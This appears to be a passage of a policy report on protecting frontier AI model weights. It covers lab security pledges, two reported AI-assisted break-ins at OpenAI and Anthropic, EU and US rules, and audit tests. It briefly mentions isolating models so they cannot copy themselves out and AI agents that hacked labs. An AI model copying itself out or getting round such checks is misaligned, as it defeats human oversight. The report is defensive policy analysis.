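### Anthropic's promises

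Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is voluntary and ties security to what a model can do. In May 2025 the company activated its "AI Safety Level 3" (ASL-3) protections because it could not rule out that its newest model would help someone develop biological weapons. ASL-3 differs from RAND's similarly named SL3, mainly in how it deals with insiders.

SL3 is meant to stop insiders. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect eight days before the company activated ASL-3, excluded "sophisticated insiders" from the threats that ASL-3 must stop. These include staff with lasting access to systems that process the weights. The policy also excluded any insider working for a state, whereas the previous version had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised. An engineer who works with the weights every day could therefore steal them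 without Anthropic having broken its promise.

Anthropic gives its reasons in the list of changes at the end of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). It was concerned about large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and thought they were more likely to get one by jailbreaking the public product than through theft. It also thought so few employees could steal the weights that they didn't affect the risk much.

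Neither reason is very reassuring. A single employee who published the weights would give an unguarded model to everyone with the hardware to run it. A small group can also pose a real risk. If 50 employees could steal the weights and each had an independent 0.1 per cent chance of doing so in a given year, the chance of at least one theft that year would be 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5 per cent.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy, saying it wanted to make its decisions more transparent and accountable (Anthropic, 2026). The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors' actions from what it thinks the whole industry should do. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, points out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy had presented some of these industry-wide recommendations as Anthropic's own commitments.

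Three of the thresholds in the current version, which took effect on 8 July 2026, bear directly on theft:

| What a model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for every frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 protections or better | Precautions against opportunistic theft of weights |
| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more uses | Security roughly in line with RAND's SL4 |
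| Automate or dramatically speed up research in fields such as AI | Ambitious research projects on security, and central logs of AI development that AI searches for threats, including insiders | Roughly SL4, with controls that hold even against the chief executive and the most privileged engineers |

The policy covers insiders again, but it only recommends the strict standard rather than requiring it. Anthropic itself plans to log insiders' activity and look for suspicious behavior, which may reveal a theft without preventing it.

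Anthropic attributes the retreat to competition. It argues that if one developer paused to improve its protections and others did not, the least careful companies would set the pace. This is the same problem as in the earlier example of two laboratories that both skip a worthwhile security programme. The argument is stronger against a long pause than against two-person approval or narrower access, which a company can adopt alone at modest cost.

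The company also stopped listing the controls it would need for future models, because it found such lists too rigid. It now prefers to ask whether a developer can make a strong argument that its models are safe. This leaves room for better methods but makes the promise harder to check, because reasonable people are more likely to disagree about whether an argument is strong than about whether a control works, which an assessor can test.

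Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. At least one outside reviewer must see a nearly complete version if the report covers a model that has crossed the third threshold in the table and the public version leaves out information needed to judge the risk. The reviewer must have no financial interest in Anthropic and is asked to comment publicly within 30 days. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from the company's management, approves the choice of reviewer and can request a review at other times.

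A reviewer of this kind reads a report and asks questions about it, but does not test security by trying to steal a model. About once a year Anthropic also hires an outside party to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures, but that review does not cover whether the procedures worked. Staff may be the more effective check. At least 200 employees see each report in full, and they can anonymously report a breach of the policy to an executive outside the reporting line of the person who runs it.

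### OpenAI and the other laboratories

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds. A model that reaches "High" capability in a dangerous field must have sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" must also have them during development. An internal group recommends safeguards, executives accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

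OpenAI's Preparedness Framework triggers security controls when a model reaches High capability in biology and chemistry, hacking or AI self-improvement, according to an outside summary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. The company had not specified what it would do at the Critical threshold. *Closing the AI Security Gap* also found the details of the extra protection vague or missing.

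In August 2026 OpenAI said it had preliminary evidence that its Astra model might meet the Critical threshold for hacking. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that by then the company was already tightening network access and permissions across its research systems and preparing a new version of the framework. OpenAI did act on the warning sign, but outsiders had no earlier list of measures to hold it to.

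On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties. It is more specific about daily practice, and lists encryption of unreleased weights, approval by several people, screening and training of employees and contractors, and monitoring for unusual behaviour. OpenAI also has outside auditors examine its controls for SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certification, whose limits an earlier section described.

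The framework does not name the attackers these measures should stop. It says that several people must approve access to weights, but not whether OpenAI expects to withstand a criminal gang, a recruited employee or a foreign intelligence service. It covers insiders and states no exceptions, but it also sets no standard for judging whether the protection is good enough.

The other three laboratories published promises of varying precision in 2025. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework used RAND's scale to recommend SL2 for models that could give serious help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. xAI said its security was sufficient to stop a motivated attacker without state backing from stealing critical information about its models. Meta said it would restrict access to a model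 with critical risks to a small number of experts and protect it from theft as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable. The commercial condition allows managers to reject a measure because it costs too much.

### Two break-ins

In July 2026, Hacktron AI's researchers went from their first discovery to OpenAI's internal code in less than 72 hours, according to CBS News' *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT* (2026). They spent under $3,000 on AI tools, according to Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026). They told OpenAI, which responded promptly and said it had taken steps to reduce the risk of similar attacks.

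In October, it became public that Cathedral Systems had gained access to Anthropic's systems. According to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, Cathedral's human researchers tried for a few days without success before AI agents got in within 12 hours. The agents reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages, some of them about Anthropic's most advanced models.

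The two companies disagree about how serious this was. Anthropic said Cathedral had reached a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, but no source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude. It said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off the access the same day. It accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security and of breaking the rules of Anthropic's reward programme by not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to a minimum.

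Both have an interest in their version. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and Cathedral sells AI-based cybersecurity to the US government. Infobae also quotes Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI company Cognition, who has less at stake and reviewed the findings for the Washington Post. He said that Cathedral had found something big, that connections to outside suppliers' software were a huge problem for any company, and that Anthropic could have done much better.

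Nobody took model weights in either case, which fits the companies' claim that they guard the weights more closely than the rest of their business. This is weak evidence, because it is unclear how hard either group of attackers tried to reach the weights. The attackers did reach code and research discussions, where algorithmic insights are kept, so a laboratory can lose those insights even if it keeps every promise it has made about weights.

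RAND's second class of attacker has several weeks and a budget of up to $10,000. Hacktron spent less than a third of that budget on AI, not counting the researchers' own time. OpenAI's audits and certificates had not prevented the entry, since an audit tests only the controls within its scope and an attacker can look for weaknesses elsewhere.

### What the law requires

Three sets of rules now apply to frontier developers, or soon will.

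| Rule | When it applies | Security duty | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties since 2 August 2025, enforcement by the European Commission since 2 August 2026 | Adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models and the hardware they run on | 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Since 1 January 2026 | Publish and follow a framework that covers the security of unreleased weights | $1 million per violation |
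| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Publish and follow a similar framework | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

The EU's rule is the most demanding. Companies can show that they comply with the AI Act by following the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, though it must still comply with the act.

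A company that signs must set a security goal that names the attackers it intends to stop, which must include insiders and outside attackers without state backing. The code's measures against insiders require companies to check the background of anyone who could gain access to unreleased weights, train staff to recognise and report insider threats, run models in isolated environments so that they cannot copy themselves out, and check training data for tampering. A company may use other measures if they achieve the same aims.

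OpenAI's published list of measures closely follows the code's headings, so the code has at least shaped what companies disclose. But the public sees only a summary of each company's framework, and the European Commission sees the rest. This is a reasonable way to protect sensitive details if the Commission has enough staff who can judge them.

California's SB 53 works mainly through disclosure. A large developer must describe how it protects unreleased weights from people inside and outside the company. It can choose a low standard, but it must keep to what it publishes, and the state attorney general can sue if it doesn't. This makes a formerly voluntary promise legally enforceable. The law does not necessarily cover every promise, because Anthropic addresses legal requirements such as SB 53 in documents separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy.

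The Californian and European rules differ most sharply on reporting the theft of model weights. In California, a developer must report a theft to the state as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. Under the EU code, a company has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model, including the theft of its weights. The European deadline is much more useful because it gives governments a chance to prepare before anyone is hurt.

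New York copied much of California's approach. It requires developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours and creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee them. Neither state requires an independent security audit.

The fines also differ greatly in size. In the invented example from the section on managers, a security programme cost the company $1 billion more than it gained. A fine of $1 million is a thousandth of that. For a company that earned as much all year as Anthropic did in the third quarter of 2026, about $67 billion, the maximum European fine would be about $2 billion. Managers who cared only about money would adopt the programme if they thought they otherwise had at least an even chance of receiving that fine. The Commission has had the power to impose these fines for only four months, so it is too early to know how it will use that power.

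### Lessons from other industries

Governments and industry bodies have made companies in other fields meet security standards for decades. Mitch and colleagues examined their enforcement methods for the RAND report that also compared security standards and personnel vetting. They describe their sample as seven American regimes, but their overview lists eight.

| Industry | Who oversees security | What happened |
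|---|---|---|
| Chemical plants | Department of Homeland Security | Officials did not update their cybersecurity guidance for over ten years, and the programme's legal authority expired in 2023 |
| Electricity | An industry body, NERC, with a federal regulator | Some companies did not fully follow voluntary standards, and Congress made them enforceable in 2005 |
| Nuclear power | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | It can withdraw a plant's licence, and it concentrates inspections on plants with repeated or serious problems |
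| Classified contracts | A Department of Defense agency | Contractors that fail can lose the right to do classified work |
| Other sensitive defence contracts | Department of Defense | Contractors vouched for themselves until a 2019 audit found that some lacked basic controls |
| Cloud services for government | The FedRAMP office | Approval took so long that some agencies used unapproved services |
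| Health care | Department of Health and Human Services | The number of investigators fell by 30 per cent between 2010 and 2023 while complaints rose |
| Payment cards | A council set up by the industry | Some scanning tools missed known flaws, so companies with serious weaknesses received certificates |

Mitch and colleagues use these cases to identify four things that a regime needs: an overseer with enough authority, money and expertise; clear requirements; a way to verify that companies meet them; and consequences for those that don't. The failures in the table show what happens when one is missing. For example, NERC had no power to enforce its standards. The health department did have enforcement power, but at one point it had only 60 investigators for more than a million organisations.

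The evidence on verification is the most useful for AI. When the health department relied on organisations to assess themselves, it had little idea how many were breaking the rules. It then audited a sample and found widespread failures, including organisations without basic safeguards for patients' records. The defence contractors that had vouched for their own security lacked ordinary measures such as multi-factor authentication, and many now need an outside assessment to win contracts. There is no obvious reason to expect AI laboratories to judge themselves more strictly.

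Overseers rarely used their harshest penalties. Most first gave a company a deadline to fix the problem, and many helped it work out how. They also used publicity. The health department keeps a public list of breaches affecting more than 500 people, which the industry calls the "wall of shame".

Too little information was public for the study to show which regimes produced the best security, so its four elements describe what tends to go wrong more than what is proven to work. Its 17 interviews included relatively few current laboratory employees, and some officials were reluctant to talk during the change of administration in early 2025.

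### Four ways to oversee laboratories

Mitch and colleagues apply these lessons in four possible arrangements for frontier AI. The ratings are their own judgement.

| Arrangement | Security reached | Likely compliance | Burden on developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding government standards | High | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry body | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
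| Voluntary cooperation with government | Low | Low | Low |

Under binding standards, Congress would authorize a body in the Commerce Department to set requirements for every developer of high-risk models. Companies would submit a security plan, report serious incidents within 72 hours, and admit inspectors and government hackers. Mitch and colleagues suggest fines that begin at $10 million for a critical failure, with perhaps $5 million more for each day it continues. At that rate, the fines would reach $1 billion after 198 days. Managers would probably worry more about the regulator's power to halt training until the company fixed the problem.

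Authorisation for federal use would extend FedRAMP to the developers of models that government agencies use. It is the quickest of the binding arrangements because it needs no new law. However, a developer could avoid it by giving up federal business, and the officials who set the requirements would know that companies might leave if they asked for too much.

An industry body could write better requirements than the government because its members know how laboratories work, but it would also need to punish members that break them. Payment card companies set up their own council after widespread fraud, and merchants have good reason to comply with its rules because they want to accept cards. A laboratory has no such reason to fear expulsion from an AI body unless customers, insurers or governments require the body's certificate.

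Voluntary cooperation gives companies help that only the government can provide, such as intelligence about attackers and assistance with vetting. President Trump's June 2026 memorandum, NSPM-11, follows this approach. This approach can improve security only at companies that already want help.

Laboratories and Congress could combine these arrangements by following the example of the electricity industry, which wrote standards, learned which of them worked, and then asked Congress for the power to enforce them. Laboratories could start with RAND's list of SL3 controls and an industry certificate while Congress prepares a law making the certificate compulsory for the most capable models. The law should have a deadline, because the electricity industry took decades and several large blackouts to complete this process.

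### Would companies comply only on paper?

Security experts told Mitch and colleagues that detailed rules can encourage companies to tick boxes and assume they are secure. But a security manager who worked under the rules for classified contracts found detailed rules easier to understand and follow. Both views can be right, because a rule that requires a fence is easy to check but of little use to a laboratory in the middle of an open university campus.

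Rules that state only the result, such as "no criminal group can copy the weights", avoid this problem, but someone then has to decide whether the company's plan would achieve the result, and the company will probably argue for the cheapest plan. Mitch and colleagues therefore combine fixed rules for basic measures with required results for defence against states.

Having testers attack the system is the best protection against compliance that exists only on paper. A company can write an excellent policy on two-person approval, but if a tester copies a file without a second person's approval, the policy has failed. The payment card example shows that the tests need checking too. An overseer could occasionally plant a known weakness and see whether the assessors find it.

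### Would the rules harm smaller firms?

Compliance costs fall more heavily on small companies. Many start-ups with fewer than 50 employees told the US government that its security rules made it hard to enter defence contracting. Small health care providers struggled to complete the risk assessments that the law required. In AI, a costly rule could protect the largest laboratories from new competitors, and some of those laboratories might welcome it for that reason.

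Mitch and colleagues propose reducing the burden by sorting developers by how much computing power they used to train a model. Those above 10²⁶ operations would face the strictest rules, those between 10²³ and 10²⁶ would need a basic plan and a yearly audit, and the rest would mainly register and certify their own compliance. Computing power is easy to measure, and sorting by it exempts most small companies from the expensive requirements.

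Computing power is a poor measure of danger over time, though. If better methods halve the computing power needed for a given ability every eight months, as the estimate cited earlier suggests, then a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today will need a tenth as many in about 27 months (8 × log₂(10)). A company could then train an equally capable model and fall into the middle tier. The regulator would have to lower the threshold regularly, or decide which companies need the strictest rules by testing what their models can do.

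### What could an auditor check without learning the secrets?

A laboratory has good reasons not to publish its defences. A description of its monitoring would help a thief evade detection, and customers do not need to know which alarms protect which server. But if a laboratory says only that its security is excellent, nobody outside can tell whether that is true. An independent auditor can check the claim, and many useful tests disclose very little about the defences.

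| The laboratory's claim | A test | What stays secret |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can copy the weights alone | An engineer tries to copy a worthless file held under the same controls | The weights |
| At most 20 people can make copies | The auditor counts permissions on a list with numbers instead of names | Who the people are |
| Two people approved every transfer | A program compares all transfers with all approvals and reports only the number that don't match | Which models moved, and where |
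| Data cannot leave faster than the cap | The auditor sends out random data at increasing speed | All real data |
| Departing staff lose access at once | The auditor compares leaving dates with the dates on which accounts closed | What the staff worked on |
| Servers run only approved software | The auditor compares digital fingerprints of the running software with those on the approved list | The source code |

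A digital fingerprint is a short number calculated from a file. Any change to the file almost certainly changes the number, but nobody can work back from the number to the contents. Fingerprints also help guard against a dishonest laboratory. If the laboratory gives the auditor a fingerprint of each day's logs, it can't alter those logs later without detection. To test whether the logs were complete when fingerprinted, the auditor can carry out a few harmless actions at random times and check that they appear.

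The third test uses every transfer because a sample could easily miss a theft. Suppose the auditor checks a sample of 59 transfers and finds that each had two approvals. If 5 per cent of all transfers had lacked a second approval, the chance of the sample missing them all would be 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5 per cent, so the auditor can be fairly confident that the problem isn't widespread. But if only one transfer in 1,000 was unauthorised, a sample of 59 would have about a 6 per cent chance of including it. A program can check every transfer with little effort.

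The auditor could then publish a short statement listing the assets and attackers covered, the date, and the number of tests and failures. Readers would learn whether the protection worked without learning how to defeat it. If a failure is serious, the auditor could tell the regulator at once and the public after the laboratory has fixed it.

Some claims are much harder to verify. An auditor can examine every copy of the weights that the laboratory knows about and still miss one it has forgotten. Nobody can inspect what researchers remember, so tests of how well a laboratory protects its algorithmic insights can cover documents and permissions but not conversations.

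Auditors are also a security risk, because someone who has tested the defences of several laboratories knows a great deal that a foreign state would like to learn. Laboratories should treat auditors as insiders, vetting them and giving them narrow access that ends on a set date.

### Internal auditors

A company can also employ internal auditors to check its controls on the board's behalf, as banks and listed companies normally do. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) explain in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that internal auditors report directly to the board and should have unrestricted access to company information. They could have a role under the EU code, which requires each company to make its board or a similar body responsible for assurance that risk management is adequate.

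Auditors could examine how a model behaves, whether the systems around it work, and whether the company makes decisions properly. To assess whether someone could steal the model, they need to look at access controls, logs and the response to incidents, because tests of its behaviour don't measure this. Gomez and colleagues expect auditing these security measures to cost less and interrupt releases less than testing the models, because it relies more on ordinary IT auditing skills. The results also stay valid for longer, since access controls change more slowly than the methods people use to trick a model.

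Audits of decision-making cost even less. An internal auditor who regularly reviewed employees' warnings could have told OpenAI's directors about the emails that preceded the Hugging Face incident, without asking the executives who had rejected the warnings.

The weak point of internal auditors is their independence, because the company pays them and a founder with a strong personality may have more influence over the board than they do. Hiring an outside firm to do all the work would help but would let more outsiders see sensitive information. Gomez and colleagues favour a mixture, in which a senior employee leads the audits and brings in outside specialists. The employee can see everything, while each specialist sees only what one test requires. Specialists could work in a "clean room", a controlled space where they can examine documents but not take copies.

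A large developer releases a major model roughly every 110 days, according to figures that Gomez and colleagues cite, so an annual audit could miss three releases. Automatic checks of permissions and transfers can run every day. People can then review slower questions once or twice a year, and sooner after a serious incident or a major change to the systems that hold the weights.
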